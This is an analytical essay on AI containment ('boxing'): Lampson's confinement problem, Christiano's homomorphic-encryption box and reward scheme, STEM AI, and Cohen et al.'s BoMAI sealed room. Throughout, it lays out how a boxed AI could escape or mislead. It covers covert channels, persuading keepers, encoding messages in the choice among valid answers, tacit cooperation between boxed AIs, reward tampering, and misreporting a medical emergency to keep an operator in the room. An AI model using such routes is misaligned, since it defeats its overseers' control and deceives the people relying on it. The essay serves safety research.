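# Containment as a basis for AI oversight: designs that seal off the AI or its human problem-solvers, and the case against relying on them

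## What is sealed off, and what the seal must stop

Containment, also called boxing, limits what an AI can affect or learn by restricting the channels between it and the rest of the world. Much other work on AI safety tries to give a system good aims or find out whether it has them. People who propose containment assume the aims may be bad or unknown, and look for a design in which this matters less. They give the AI a narrow job, such as answering questions, and put a boundary between it and whatever it could damage.

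Testing is one reason to want such a boundary. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Its developers would learn about its intelligence and motives mainly by testing it, but the tests themselves could be dangerous if the system is capable enough, so the developers need a container before they know whether the system is dangerous. According to the paper, the container has to prevent the AI from tampering with its surroundings without authorization. It also has to keep the developers' observations trustworthy, so that logs show what the system computed even if it tries to mislead the people reading them.

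Stuart Armstrong offered another reason in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. If libertarians, communists and religious groups each built an autonomous AI that they considered safe, each group would have to put most of its own values into the machine, so the machines would differ. But all of them could agree that a question-answering AI is safe if it stays in its box and answers accurately. That specification is far shorter, and Armstrong concluded that the problem is strictly easier. His conclusion depends on how briefly "stays in its box" can be specified. Armstrong found it awkward to define, since the definition has to allow waste heat from the computer to leave the box but not a laser beam.

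### The terms

A channel is any path, intended or not, by which information or influence crosses the boundary. A side channel is an unintended one, such as a computer's heat, timing or radiation. Computer scientists often use "covert channel" to mean much the same thing. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, gives system load and power consumption as examples, and describes timing channels as those that convey information through when something happens.

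An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. A checker is a simple, trusted procedure that accepts or rejects an answer without trusting its author, as a program can check each step of a mathematical proof. A reverse box is a sealed program that the AI runs or evaluates from outside but must not influence, so the seal protects the program from the AI.

### Where the idea comes from

The problem of confining a program is older than most worries about powerful AI. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Known techniques could already stop the program from reading unauthorized files, but it was harder to stop it from passing the customer's data to the program's owner. Such a leak is also harder to notice than wrong output, because it generally leaves no evidence.

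Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three classes. A program can use storage that an outside program later reads. It can use a legitimate channel, such as the owner's bill for the service. It can also use a covert channel, which was never meant to carry information, such as its effect on the speed of the whole machine. Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would close all three. Lampson rejected this "total isolation" as impractical because ordinary computing relies on the supervisor, the trusted software that allocates the machine's resources, and even routine interactions with it can carry a signal.

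The rules Lampson proposed instead are more permissive. Any program that the confined program calls must also be confined, unless the customer trusts it. The customer determines everything the confined program feeds into legitimate and covert channels. The bill, for instance, follows from a price list published beforehand. The supervisor then enforces those values, if necessary by slowing the program down. Where enforcement is too burdensome, the customer can accept some leakage up to a set limit. Lampson thought restricting the form of the bill would cut the leak through it to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would be much harder. These rules require a complete list of channels, and he doubted anyone could compile one rigorously for even a moderately complex system.

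Lampson's rules do not protect the customer from the program's output, because the customer is its proper recipient. When the program is a capable AI, the customer becomes one of the people most at risk.

The philosopher David Chalmers described this difficulty in 2010 when he considered a "leakproof" simulated world. Researchers would create AI inside a virtual environment, observe its behavior, and then decide whether to give it access to their own world. Chalmers thought a truly leakproof version was impossible or at least pointless, because watching the simulation lets information out, and a system far more intelligent than its makers could use what they see to persuade them to release it. To have any hope of success, researchers would therefore have to keep information from leaking in as well as out, so that the AI knew nothing of human psychology and as little as possible about its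 designers. He did not expect this to contain a superintelligence, but for early systems he still thought it safer than building AI into physical bodies.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines the oracle, an AI that acts on the world only through its answers, and finds considerable challenges even in this narrow role.

### Four arrangements

Later designs differ in what they put inside the boundary, and in who acts on what comes out.

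| What the boundary separates | What the AI does | What may cross | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alone, from everyone else | Answers questions or solves set problems | Questions and data inward; outward, a very short answer or one that a checker has accepted | The people who asked |
| The AI and its human judge, from everyone else | Works for reward that the judge gives | Nothing until the judge leaves; then whatever the judge carries out | The judge and others outside |
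| Human problem-solvers in a program, from the AI outside | Runs the program or reasons about its result, and takes that result as its goal | Starting material inward, before the program runs; the finished result outward | The outer AI |
| Another system, from the world, with the AI as judge between them | Approves or blocks each proposed action | Proposals to the judge; approved actions to the world | The other system, once it has approval |

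An ordinary oracle is an AI sealed off by itself. In its strictest form, the AI is in an encrypted box, and outsiders can decrypt only an answer that has passed a check. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes a design in which the human operator who gives the rewards is sealed in a room with the computer.

The arrangement with people inside and the AI outside reverses the usual one. The problem-solvers would be emulations, programs that reproduce a particular person's thinking. They would reflect for as long as they needed and then produce a result, and the outer AI's goal would be whatever that result specified. Defining a goal as the conclusion of human reflection is called indirect normativity. Christiano (2012) wrote out such a goal precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, but said that it was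 not an adequate solution to the control problem.

An AI used as a judge only approves or blocks actions that another system proposes. It is the least physically separated of the four, since approved actions go straight into the world.

How much harm a mistake can do depends partly on the last column of the table. A person can still decline to use an oracle's bad answer, but if the sealed problem-solvers return a bad goal, a powerful AI pursues it, possibly without any human decision in between. A gatekeeper's wrong approval has a similar effect, but only for one action at a time.

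### What has to be stopped

Disconnecting an AI from the network closes only some of the channels through which it could send information out. Babcock and colleagues specify that an AGI container must also prevent radio interference, stop any information from being stored between tests, and keep experiments on shared hardware from signalling to each other. The timing of an answer can also carry information, even when the answer is a single bit. In the essay *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Paul Christiano therefore proposed placing an automatic filter between the AI and its owner that would report after exactly ten minutes, whatever the AI had done. He later withdrew the scheme because of a flaw in its incentives, but the reason for fixing the time still holds. For the physical barrier, Armstrong preferred crude precautions to clever ones because an AI could conceivably defeat a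 very advanced electronic lock but, without limbs, could not break down a wall.

A permitted answer can also do harm. Christiano pointed out that a valid proof of a theorem might contain a coded threat to its readers, and that a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI. A checker does not remove this danger, because it only establishes that the answer meets the stated conditions. Many answers may meet them, and the AI chooses which one to send. Longer answers give the AI more room to use that choice for some other purpose.

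The people who read the answers face a more ordinary risk, which is persuasion. An oracle could offer an altruist the end of poverty or disease, and offer someone else a private reward. The evidence usually cited is a set of role-playing games in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and other people played its keepers, who stood to gain ten dollars by refusing to let it out. According to Armstrong, Yudkowsky persuaded three of the five keepers to release it. Five informal games with such small stakes cannot establish how often real operators would give in, but they do show that argument alone sometimes works, even at a human level of skill. Babcock and his co-authors concluded that nobody should hold two-way conversations with an untrusted AGI beyond some level of intelligence, and that beyond a higher level even its log files need careful handling.

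Armstrong also considered an oracle that, without needing to persuade anyone, becomes so important to the economy that nobody dares to turn it off. Limiting its answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" would slow an attempt at manipulation, but the oracle could still push human development in one direction through the content of its answers.

Information moving inward matters because an AI needs to know about the outside world to plan against it. Armstrong ranked limiting what the AI is told among the less useful measures. How much a question reveals depends on how well its reader can draw inferences about the world from small clues, and a superintelligence would do this better than the people who wrote the question. They could not calculate how much they had revealed, and would not know when they had made a mistake. Chalmers saw the same problem with simulated worlds, because the design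 of such a world contains information about its designers.

In a reverse box, the seal must instead protect the people inside from the AI outside. The outer AI will pursue whatever goal the sealed program returns, so it would gain by steering the program towards a goal that is easy to achieve. The simplest defence is a program that takes no input from the AI before returning its result. This blocks direct influence, but the people inside may still think about the outer AI, or partially simulate it to see what it would do with the goal they are drafting. The AI could then influence them through their own predictions of its behaviour.

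### Unable to, or with no reason to

Lampson's rules, Armstrong's concrete bunker and an encrypted box are all meant to make a program unable to affect anything outside. Other designs are meant to leave the AI with no reason to do so. Armstrong called the first approach capability control and the second motivational control, and they fail in different ways.

The sealed room combines them. Its AI is a myopic agent, meaning that it maximises reward within the current episode, a bounded stretch of interaction. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode, and by then it has received all of that episode's rewards. Changing the outside world therefore gains it nothing, although it can still do so eventually, through an operator who has read what it wrote. Cohen and colleagues claim that it has "no incentive to shape the outside world", and they prove this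 for what the agent eventually comes to believe, given a formal assumption about how it learns. The argument still depends on the physical seal. If the AI could reach past the walls during an episode, it might be able to interfere with its own reward, and the incentive would return.

*AI, cure this fake person’s fake cancer!* proposes an AI with no wall around it, whose preferences are defined entirely by what happens in a detailed model of a room containing a patient and medical equipment. The AI would look for a way to cure the modelled patient, and researchers would study the method. Since nothing outside the model would count toward its goal, the AI would have no motive to hide traps in its output. One reader objected that as long as real people can alter the model, the real world affects the modelled patient, and the AI has a reason to interfere with those people. Another replied that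 the AI would be planning inside a fixed description that it treats as the whole of reality, much as a program looks for the shortest path through a maze. That reply works for a pure planner but is much weaker for a system that learns and revises its own picture of the world, and several readers doubted that an AI without that ability would be worth having.

The choice between the two approaches depends on what designers must know for each. To make an AI unable to act, they must find every channel, because a system with a motive can use any they miss. If the AI truly has no reason to act, a missed channel does much less harm, but the designers must then be right about its aims, and containment was attractive because it seemed to make that knowledge unnecessary. Accidents are still possible even if the AI has no motive. Christiano gave the example of a cure for cancer that the AI had no hand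 in selecting. If almost all cures for cancer also happened to wipe out humanity, an ordinary one would do so without anyone intending it.

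## A sealed AI that may pass out only checked answers

Some problems are much easier to check than to solve. For example, a computer can test whether a short program reproduces a set of measurements, regardless of how the program was found. For problems like these, a developer could in principle use a very capable AI without trusting it. If people see only answers that a checker has accepted, a hostile AI can do very little except solve the problem or fail to solve it.

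The seal is hard to build because there are so many channels to close, and Lampson doubted that anyone could list them all. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010) suggests encrypting the AI itself, so that whatever leaks from the computer reveals nothing about what the AI is computing. This is the strongest form of the case for boxing, because the seal's security would rest on a mathematical proof, given certain assumptions, and much less on the builders' ability to find every channel.

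### The cryptographic box

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it, and the result is also encrypted. In the version Christiano used, anyone can encrypt with a public key, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt. A program is also data, so operators can encrypt an AI's code and have a computer run it. Someone watching the computer learns only the length of the code.

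This works because any program with a time limit can be rewritten as a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications on bits, and the encryption allows both operations on encrypted bits. Even a choice between two branches can be written this way, since *c*·*x* + (1 − *c*)·*y* equals *x* when *c* is 1 and *y* when *c* is 0. The computer works out both branches every time because it cannot determine which one the program needs. It therefore performs the same operations in the same order whatever the AI is thinking about, so the AI could not spell out a threat in the pattern of its branches, as one reader of Christiano's essay worried it might.

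Christiano's procedure, adapted to any question with a checkable answer, has five steps:

1. The operators encrypt the AI's code, and any data they want it to have, with the public key. They keep the secret key away from the computer.
2. The computer runs the encrypted AI for a fixed time. The AI writes its answer, which is encrypted like everything else in the box.
3. The operators destroy the AI.
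4. The computer runs the checker on the encrypted answer. This gives a single encrypted bit, pass or fail, and the operators decrypt that bit alone.
5. If the answer failed, they stop. If it passed, they decrypt the output they have agreed to read.

Christiano's own, more ambitious example was to ask an unfriendly AI to design a friendly one, meaning one whose aims are safe for people. The operators would run the new AI under encryption too, and decrypt only its message. This plan needs a checker that can certify a whole AI as friendly, which Yudkowsky thought people were very unlikely to have before they could build a friendly AI themselves. Christiano agreed that the friendliness test was the weak point, but the box would also work with a much simpler checker. He suggested one that accepts a short program if it correctly predicts a body of physical data.

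The AI no longer exists by the time anyone learns anything, so it cannot bargain or react. A reader asked what would stop the AI from replacing the checker with a corrupted copy. Christiano replied that the AI's only contact with the checker is a string of bits of an agreed length, and that programmers can already prove how a simple program will behave on every such string. His rule was never to use a checker more powerful than one can verify.

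Another reader proposed using several checkers in a row. If two checkers each have a one-in-two chance of containing a flaw that the AI can exploit, and the flaws are independent, the AI gets past both one time in four. A third reader answered that nobody could know the flaws were independent. That seems right when the AI is better at finding flaws than the people who wrote the checkers, so adding a second checker is a poor substitute for proving that the first has no exploitable flaw.

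### What the encryption guarantees

The encryption scheme formally guarantees that, without the secret key, no feasible computation can distinguish the encryptions of two different messages of the same length. Christiano's short proof that the box is secure relies on this guarantee. Suppose the sealed AI could affect the outside world in a way an observer could detect. If the operators instead encrypted and ran a harmless program of the same length, the effect would be absent. The observer could then tell the two encryptions apart, which the scheme rules out. The argument doesn't depend on the channel, so it covers heat, timing, radiation and channels nobody has thought of.

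However, it covers only what the AI can cause. One reader pointed out that an AI might create humanlike minds inside the box and make them suffer unless someone released it. Operators who foresaw this might feel blackmailed even without receiving a message. Christiano thought the danger was no greater than if the AI's code existed but was never run. His reply is less convincing for minds that would exist only if someone ran the code. An operator who took that possibility seriously would have a reason not to run it.

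The proof also depends on an unproved assumption about lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions or more. A typical hard problem is to find the grid point nearest to a given location. Craig Gentry showed that fully homomorphic encryption exists if a certain lattice problem is too hard to solve in practice. Nobody has proved that it is, but cryptographers believe it because many capable people have tried to solve such problems and failed.

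In November 2026 Anthropic published results, found with AI, on structured lattices, whose regular algebraic pattern makes encryption faster, and on unstructured ones, which lack that pattern. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, describes a new quantum algorithm for some structured problems. For a fixed number of structured components, each of size *n*, the running time grows as *n* to a power proportional to log *n*, far more slowly than people had believed possible. At the sizes in current American standards the attack is still infeasible, because it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Ryan (2026) also concluded, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, that no practical attack exists.

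Both assessments cover ordinary secure communication, not homomorphic encryption, but most homomorphic schemes rely on the same family of problems. They may also be more exposed to the new algorithm. According to CIRG, the speed-up applies as the size of each component grows, and the current encryption standard keeps that size at 256 and gets its strength from extra components. Practical homomorphic schemes usually have a single component with a size in the thousands or more. CIRG's estimates of the computing an attack would need don't cover these schemes, so they need a new estimate, but there is no evidence here of a break. Unstructured lattices looked stronger in the same work, and a cautious builder could use them and accept an even slower box.

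Goldwasser (2026), a leading cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, took an encouraging view of such episodes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. She argues that confidence in a cryptographic system should come from the attacks it has withstood, so a powerful new attacker can help people learn which systems deserve it. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* raises a bleaker possibility, that secure public-key encryption may not exist, which would remove the basis for the box's security. It cites an August 2026 attack, found with AI assistance, on a scheme that had survived for nearly fifty years and does not use lattices. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in other encryption widely used on the internet, though not in the newer American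 standards.

None of these findings breaks the box, but they matter because the box has to hold against systems more capable than the ones that produced them, and because people tend to discover that a problem was easy only after someone has solved it. If the lattice assumption failed, so would the proof, but the AI would not automatically be free, because someone outside would still have to decode the computation. The failure would therefore be most dangerous if other powerful AIs already existed.

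### The secret key

Someone has to keep the secret key, because without it nobody could decrypt even the pass-or-fail bit. Any computer that uses the key leaks a little information about it as radiation, and Christiano thought a sufficiently powerful AI with enough sensor data might reconstruct the key. He suggested running the computations that use the key on a quantum computer, which could probably guarantee that nothing leaked. For a full proof of security, he would have split the key so that nobody could recover it without interacting with the pieces, but revealing the answer at the end would then require another cryptographic technique.

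*Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a project plan from December 2023, builds on Christiano's design and aims to remove its mathematical assumption. Perfect secrecy means that even an observer with unlimited computing power learns nothing. However, such schemes work only on quantum computers, and operators who want an answer must still decrypt it.

The key also decrypts answers that have failed the check. One reader noted that a curious operator might decrypt a rejected answer, and that the box needs encryption that lets operators decrypt only answers that pass. Without it, the encryption protects people from everything the AI does except the answers an operator chooses to read. The box is also slow, with an overhead that *FHE can't save us* puts at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times ordinary computation.

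### How much a valid answer can carry

Even if the encryption holds, the key is safe and the checker makes no mistakes, the AI can still communicate through its choice of answer. If a question has 1,024 (2^10) valid answers, the AI can send any of 1,024 messages, or 10 bits, by choosing which answer to give. With a million valid answers, it can send about 20 bits, enough to spell a four-letter word.

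Yes-or-no answers add up in the same way. Twenty of them allow 2^20, or about a million, different sequences, so an AI free to decide each answer could convey as much in twenty replies as by choosing once among a million solutions. The limit that matters is therefore on the total information the box has ever released.

Long answers can leak much more information. If a proof had a thousand places where either of two equivalent steps would do, the AI could use those choices to pass out 1,000 bits, roughly 200 letters of text. But the number of bits measures only how much the AI can communicate, and even one bit can do harm. A single "yes" could be disastrous if it answered the wrong question and people acted on it.

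If a question had exactly one valid answer, the AI could choose only whether to give it. Few useful questions are like that, and in his second essay of 2010 Christiano largely tries to turn the others into questions with a single valid answer.

### Rewarding the shortest answer

The second essay, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, also addresses a gap in the first: a sealed AI has no particular reason to answer. One reader of the first essay suggested that it might stay silent in the hope that its developers would try again with a similar AI and more resources. Christiano imagined a genie in a bottle that hates humanity but cares even more about being released into its own world instead of destroyed. The corresponding AI would want, above all, for someone to press its reward button before its punishment button. He thought an AI with that goal would be far easier to build than a friendly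 one.

The method suits problems whose answers a program can check. Christiano's example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The owner asks a first AI for a proof one character long. The AI gives the checker a proof if it has one, and the owner learns only whether the AI succeeded. The AI then receives the reward if it succeeded or the punishment if it failed, and its part is over. The owner creates a new AI and asks for a proof two characters long, adding a character each time until an AI succeeds. Many of these AIs are punished for failing an impossible task, but none can improve its own prospects by withholding a proof.

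Once the owner knows the length, more AIs reveal the proof one binary digit at a time by answering yes-or-no questions. Suppose the shortest valid proofs are 0110, 0111 and 1010. At least one begins with 0, so the first digit is 0. None begins with 00, so the second digit is 1. None begins with 010, so the third is also 1. Finally, 0110 is valid, so the fourth is 0. A single AI that was free to choose could have picked any of the three proofs, but this procedure selected the first in numerical order, and the AIs had no influence over the choice.

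At about two questions per digit, a trillion-digit proof would take about two trillion questions. Christiano described a shortcut that needs about 80. The owner finds the length by repeated halving, first asking for a proof of at most half a trillion digits, then adjusting the limit up or down. About 40 questions are enough, because 2^40 is roughly a trillion. The checker then adds random extra conditions, each of which about half of all possible proofs satisfy. If there are *N* valid proofs, *k* conditions leave about *N*/2^*k* of them. With 1,024 valid proofs, ten conditions leave about one, so each condition removes one bit of the AI's freedom to choose among proofs. Another 40 or so questions establish how many conditions to use. A last AI then sends the entire proof, which is safe if only one proof can still pass the checker.

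A reader objected that, without a proof of which answer was shortest, the AIs could claim to find nothing short and then supply a longer answer of their own choosing. Christiano replied that each AI only has to produce an answer within a limit, not say which answer is shortest. It cannot fake success, because the checker needs to see the answer. It can lie only by failing on purpose, and then it gets the punishment it most wants to avoid. Another reader suggested requiring a proof that the answer was the shortest, but Christiano thought that even an AI that could solve the original problem might be unable to produce one. He was content with the shortest answer the AIs could find.

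His reply assumes that each AI cares only about its own reward and nothing that comes later. Yudkowsky questioned this in the comments on the essay, suggesting that AIs in similar situations might predict one another and cooperate without exchanging messages, with some accepting punishment so that a later one could escape. Christiano answered that an AI that only wants its reward button pressed first has nothing to gain from another's escape. He agreed that the scheme would be insecure if the AIs valued a share in a later victory more than their reward. Another reader thought an AI might expect to take over the world and then find a way to undo its punishment.

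Christiano eventually conceded in two added notes. In the first, he said that he could not prove how even a simple reward-seeking AI would behave. For instance, it might suspect that it was a simulation and not press the reward button, because it believed the real button would be pressed only if the simulated AI refrained. The second note says "This scheme doesn't work at all" and credits Wei Dai and another reader, cousin_it.

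Parts of the method work even without the incentives. An AI still cannot make the checker accept a wrong answer, and in the slow version a series of conspiring AIs can together pass at most one bit per question. The faster 80-question version is less secure. If the AIs withheld answers while the owner was working out how many conditions to add, the checker would add too few, and the last AI could choose its message from many valid proofs. The faster version therefore depends on the same assumption about motives that Christiano gave up.

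### Limiting what the AI knows

Christiano was willing to give the AI in his encrypted box any information about the world, because the seal did not depend on the AI's ignorance. Other proposals also limit what the AI knows, as a second safeguard. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, included one of them, STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train the AI only on science, technology, engineering and mathematics, without data about humans, and try to keep its thinking within those subjects.

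Such an AI might be very good at designing materials without knowing anything about human psychology, or even that humans exist. It would struggle to hide a persuasive message in its choice among a million valid answers, since it would not know what persuades people. Withholding data about people during training is also more promising than hiding facts from a system that has already learned about them, although the problems, units and notation in scientific data still give some clues about humans.

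Hubinger compared the proposals partly on whether the resulting system could compete with less restricted ones. A STEM AI could not be used for any task that requires an understanding of people, and such tasks make up much of the economy. Developers would also have to start over, because today's leading language models have learned from a large part of the internet and it is too late to keep knowledge of humans out of them.

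Some contributors to LessWrong, the online forum where Christiano published both essays, nevertheless think that boxing is easier than people usually assume. A program that knows only the board game Go is harmless however well it plays, and they expect an AI that works only on science and engineering to be similarly harmless in many cases. They consider politics and social questions too dangerous for a boxed AI. They also think the box is useful for testing alignment methods.

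The comparison with Go is the weakest part of this case. The rules of Go refer to nothing outside the board, but an AI that can design new technology has to reason about the physical world, including computers like the one it runs on. Critics of STEM AI add that the general problem-solving ability needed for original science may be much the same as that needed to gain power. The argument from testing is better because it does not depend on having a box that would hold a superintelligence.

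Christiano did not think boxing was a good idea, and would have much preferred that nobody came close to building an unfriendly superintelligence. He worked on boxing because people might not be able to control when one arrived, and because he expected the exercise to teach designers other ways to make AI safe. He also thought the seal might not have to last long, since an AI that good at solving problems could soon help its owners reach a more stable position. A STEM AI would have trouble doing that, because the most pressing threat might be another developer about to build an AI without a box, and a system with no knowledge of people would be of limited help in dealing with that developer.

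## An AI and its human judge in one sealed room

No program can check whether a research plan is promising or an argument is sound, so a person has to judge. But a person who has read the AI's answer can carry its influence into the outside world. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) therefore propose sealing the judge in a room with the computer, a design they call Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. They say it is the first algorithm for general intelligence they know of that becomes indifferent, in the long run, to power over the outside world.

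### The room and the door

BoMAI works in episodes with a fixed number of steps. At each step it displays a text of limited length on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to open the room's only door, the computer completes the episode by recording an empty reply and a reward of zero for every remaining step, and then the door opens. The door locks again when an operator returns and starts the next episode.

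Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and after step 60 BoMAI persuades the operator to leave and help it take over a data centre. By the time the operator gets there, all 100 rewards are fixed, and the last 40 are zero. BoMAI is myopic and counts only the current episode's rewards, so it gains nothing from the data centre and has given up as many as 40 points. An ordinary reward-seeking AI would also count later rewards, so it would have good reason to seize control of whatever supplies them.

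Cohen and colleagues sketch a room designed to let nothing out while its door is shut. The room is glass and sits inside two concrete shells, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the shells. The computer is in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but cannot reach the hardware. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the structure. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford this, and that the operator would run much less risk than a coal miner. The seal is still imperfect, because something solid has to hold up the glass room and will carry vibrations. The builders would damp these and add noise until no more than a chosen number of bits could get through.

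The operator is there to judge, and adds nothing to safety. If a program can score the task, BoMAI can work without one.

### How BoMAI learns

BoMAI has to learn how its room works. It starts with an enormous collection of world-models, each a program that takes BoMAI's actions and gives probabilities for the replies and rewards that follow. Each model has an initial probability, which BoMAI updates by Bayes' rule as data arrive. At the start of each episode, BoMAI takes the single most probable model and finds the plan with the highest expected reward under that model.

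A learner also has to try things whose results it cannot yet predict, which is dangerous for a powerful AI. Cohen explained in the forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019) that a sufficiently curious agent would have to try even killing everyone, to make sure that this did not earn a high reward. BoMAI therefore never explores on its own. A human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses every action in exploratory episodes. The chance of such an episode is *η* times the information BoMAI expects to gain from it, up to a maximum of 1, where *η* is a constant the designers set. If *η* is 2 and the expected gain is 0.05, the chance is one in ten. BoMAI's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can gain only finite information, and the chance of exploring falls towards zero.

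Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI's predictions about the results of its own behaviour, and of the mentor's, approach the truth, and that it eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. They expect, but have not proved, that it will do far better, because people learn only a fraction of what their observations could teach them. Both proofs assume that BoMAI's collection of models includes the true environment. The collection must therefore be so large that nobody could run the algorithm, which its designers call "wildly intractable". They offer it as a theory that could guide practical approximations.

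### Two gaps in the argument

The argument about the door applies to the real room, but BoMAI plans with its model of the room. It has no motive to seek outside power only if, in that model too, nothing it causes outside can affect the current episode's reward. Early on, the model could be wrong. More experience might seem enough to fix this, since BoMAI's predictions approach the truth.

Experience is not enough to tell the AI which model of its reward is right, because two models can make the same predictions about everything that ever happens and still lead to different plans. Suppose the operator types a reward of 0.7 and the computer stores it in a memory cell. The reward could be the number the operator typed, as one model has it, or the number the cell contains later, after the door has opened. If nobody ever tampers with the cell, both models will always fit the data equally well.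 But an AI that believed the second model could hope to turn 0.7 into 1 by tricking the operator into starting some process outside that eventually changed the cell. It would then have a reason to influence the outside world even though the door and walls worked as intended.

Cohen said in the forum discussion that he took months to notice this problem. The paper's informal lesson is that a reassuring diagram of causes and effects does not guarantee that an agent in the situation it shows will behave well.

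### A penalty on memory

Data cannot rule out the stored-reward model, so BoMAI's initial probabilities have to make it unlikely. Cohen and colleagues give each world-model two working memories. One is unlimited, but the model can use it only between episodes, when it cannot output rewards. During an episode, the model can use only the other, which has a fixed number of cells, *ℓ*. The model's initial probability is proportional to *β*^*ℓ*, where *β* is between 0 and 1, so each additional cell makes the model less likely.

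The typed-reward model needs relatively few memory cells because it has to track only the room during an episode. It can compute what happened in the rest of the world after the episode ends. The stored-reward model must output each reward during the episode, and that reward depends on later events outside the room, so it has to compute those events in the limited memory as well.

If *β* is 0.5 and the stored-reward model needs 20 extra cells, its initial probability falls by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. Later evidence does not change this ratio, because both models predict the same data. However, the initial probability also depends on which program the model is, and the paper leaves that part open. If that part made the stored-reward model 2^30 times more probable than the other model, it would still be about a thousand times more probable after the penalty. Lowering *β* to 0.25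 would raise the penalty to 2^40 and reverse the result. The safety theorem therefore concerns the limit as *β* approaches zero.

A low *β* also makes BoMAI slower to learn. At 0.5, a model must predict the data better by one bit for each extra cell it uses. If a good model of the room needed a million more cells than a crude one, BoMAI would adopt it only after it had predicted the data better by a million bits, or two million at 0.25. Nobody knows which value is low enough to be safe and high enough to be useful. Wei Dai, who had helped find the flaw in Christiano's reward scheme, raised this problem about an earlier version of BoMAI that penalised computing time. Designers could start with a very cautious setting and relax it gradually, but they couldn't tell when they were about to go too far, and trial and error would not be safe. The penalty on memory has the same problem.

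### The theorem and its assumption

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if its reward corresponds to something in the real world that does not depend on outside events caused by the episode's actions. Of the typed-reward and stored-reward models, only the first is benign. An agent that plans with a benign model has nothing to gain from influencing the outside world.

Their Space Requirements Assumption is that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model does. From this they prove the Eventual Benignity theorem:

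As *β* approaches 0, the probability that there is some episode after which BoMAI's chosen model is always benign approaches 1.

For example, a designer could make this probability at least 99.9% by choosing a small enough *β*. The proof combines the assumption with two other facts. BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes as accurate as the assumption requires, and if *β* is small, BoMAI very probably stops choosing models that need more memory than the true one. Any model it chooses after that is both accurate and small, so by the assumption it is benign.

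The theorem depends on the assumption, and the evidence for the assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard. For each, they took the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median, and used the width of its widest hidden layer as a measure of memory. Widths ranged from 8 to 128 for tasks with 2 to 11 variables, and were 400 and 1,600 for two walking tasks with 24 variables. Larger environments tended to need larger networks. But the tasks were unrelated, and the agents were trained to score well, whereas the assumption is about models that predict. A better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but Cohen and colleagues found no such data. They present the figures only as a sign that the assumption is testable.

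David Krueger and another reader of the forum post gave a reason to doubt it. To predict what the operator will type, a model may have to represent what the operator expects to happen after leaving the room. The model could then reuse that work to predict the outside world with little extra computation. They were discussing the version that penalised time, but reuse could save memory too. Cohen replied that an accurate model has to include much more of the outside world than an operator would imagine, so some extra work would remain. That is plausible for a detailed model of the world but less convincing for a rough one, since the operator's expectations might be about as good as the rough model's own predictions.

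### What "asymptotically" leaves unprotected

The theorem gives no estimate of when BoMAI becomes permanently benign. Until then it might try to gain outside power, and one successful attempt could be a disaster.

Christiano argued that a result of this kind does not need a special device for the memory problem. The stored-reward model matters only when BoMAI acts on it. The two models then predict different rewards, and unless the tampering succeeds, the stored-reward model is wrong and loses probability. This can happen only a limited number of times, so BoMAI must eventually stop acting on that model. Cohen accepted the logic but wanted an algorithm that became safe without dangerous behaviour along the way. Christiano answered that this aim was stronger than what the theorem established, and that he was not convinced the device achieved it.

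He seems to be right about the theorem. It would hold even for an AI that tried to tamper with its rewards in each of its first thousand episodes, failed every time and then gave up. The penalty on memory may still help in practice, because it counts against the stored-reward model from the first episode, but the theorem does not show how much it helps.

For the early period, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument, which they call "hand-waving". BoMAI should learn quickly that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and the mentor can demonstrate this repeatedly. BoMAI never sees the outside world directly, so it should take much longer to learn enough to make plans there. But it may not learn these things in that order. An operator who wants help with cancer research will type in a great deal about the world, and an AI built on one of today's language models would know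 about the world before anyone put it in the room. Other wrong models might also predict well for a long time, such as Wei Dai's example of a program that simulates aliens with plans of their own.

### Convincing answers

Wei Dai and Christiano both pointed out that even a permanently benign BoMAI would look for answers that seem good to the operator judging it, whether or not they are true, and Cohen agreed. In Wei Dai's medical example, an operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is "yes", BoMAI has a reason to answer "no", because an operator who believes they are in danger will leave, and the remaining rewards will be zero. If this happens at step 10 of 100, BoMAI could lose 90 points by telling the truth.

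Cohen replied that BoMAI can be expected to do only tasks that the operator can reward without leaving. These include giving an answer that sounds plausible, but often not giving the true answer. The discussion also produced a partial fix, in which the operator gives a single reward for the whole episode at a time of their choosing. BoMAI would then lose nothing if the operator entered the reward and left early, so it would no longer have a reason to keep a sick person in the room. It would still choose the answer that sounded better.

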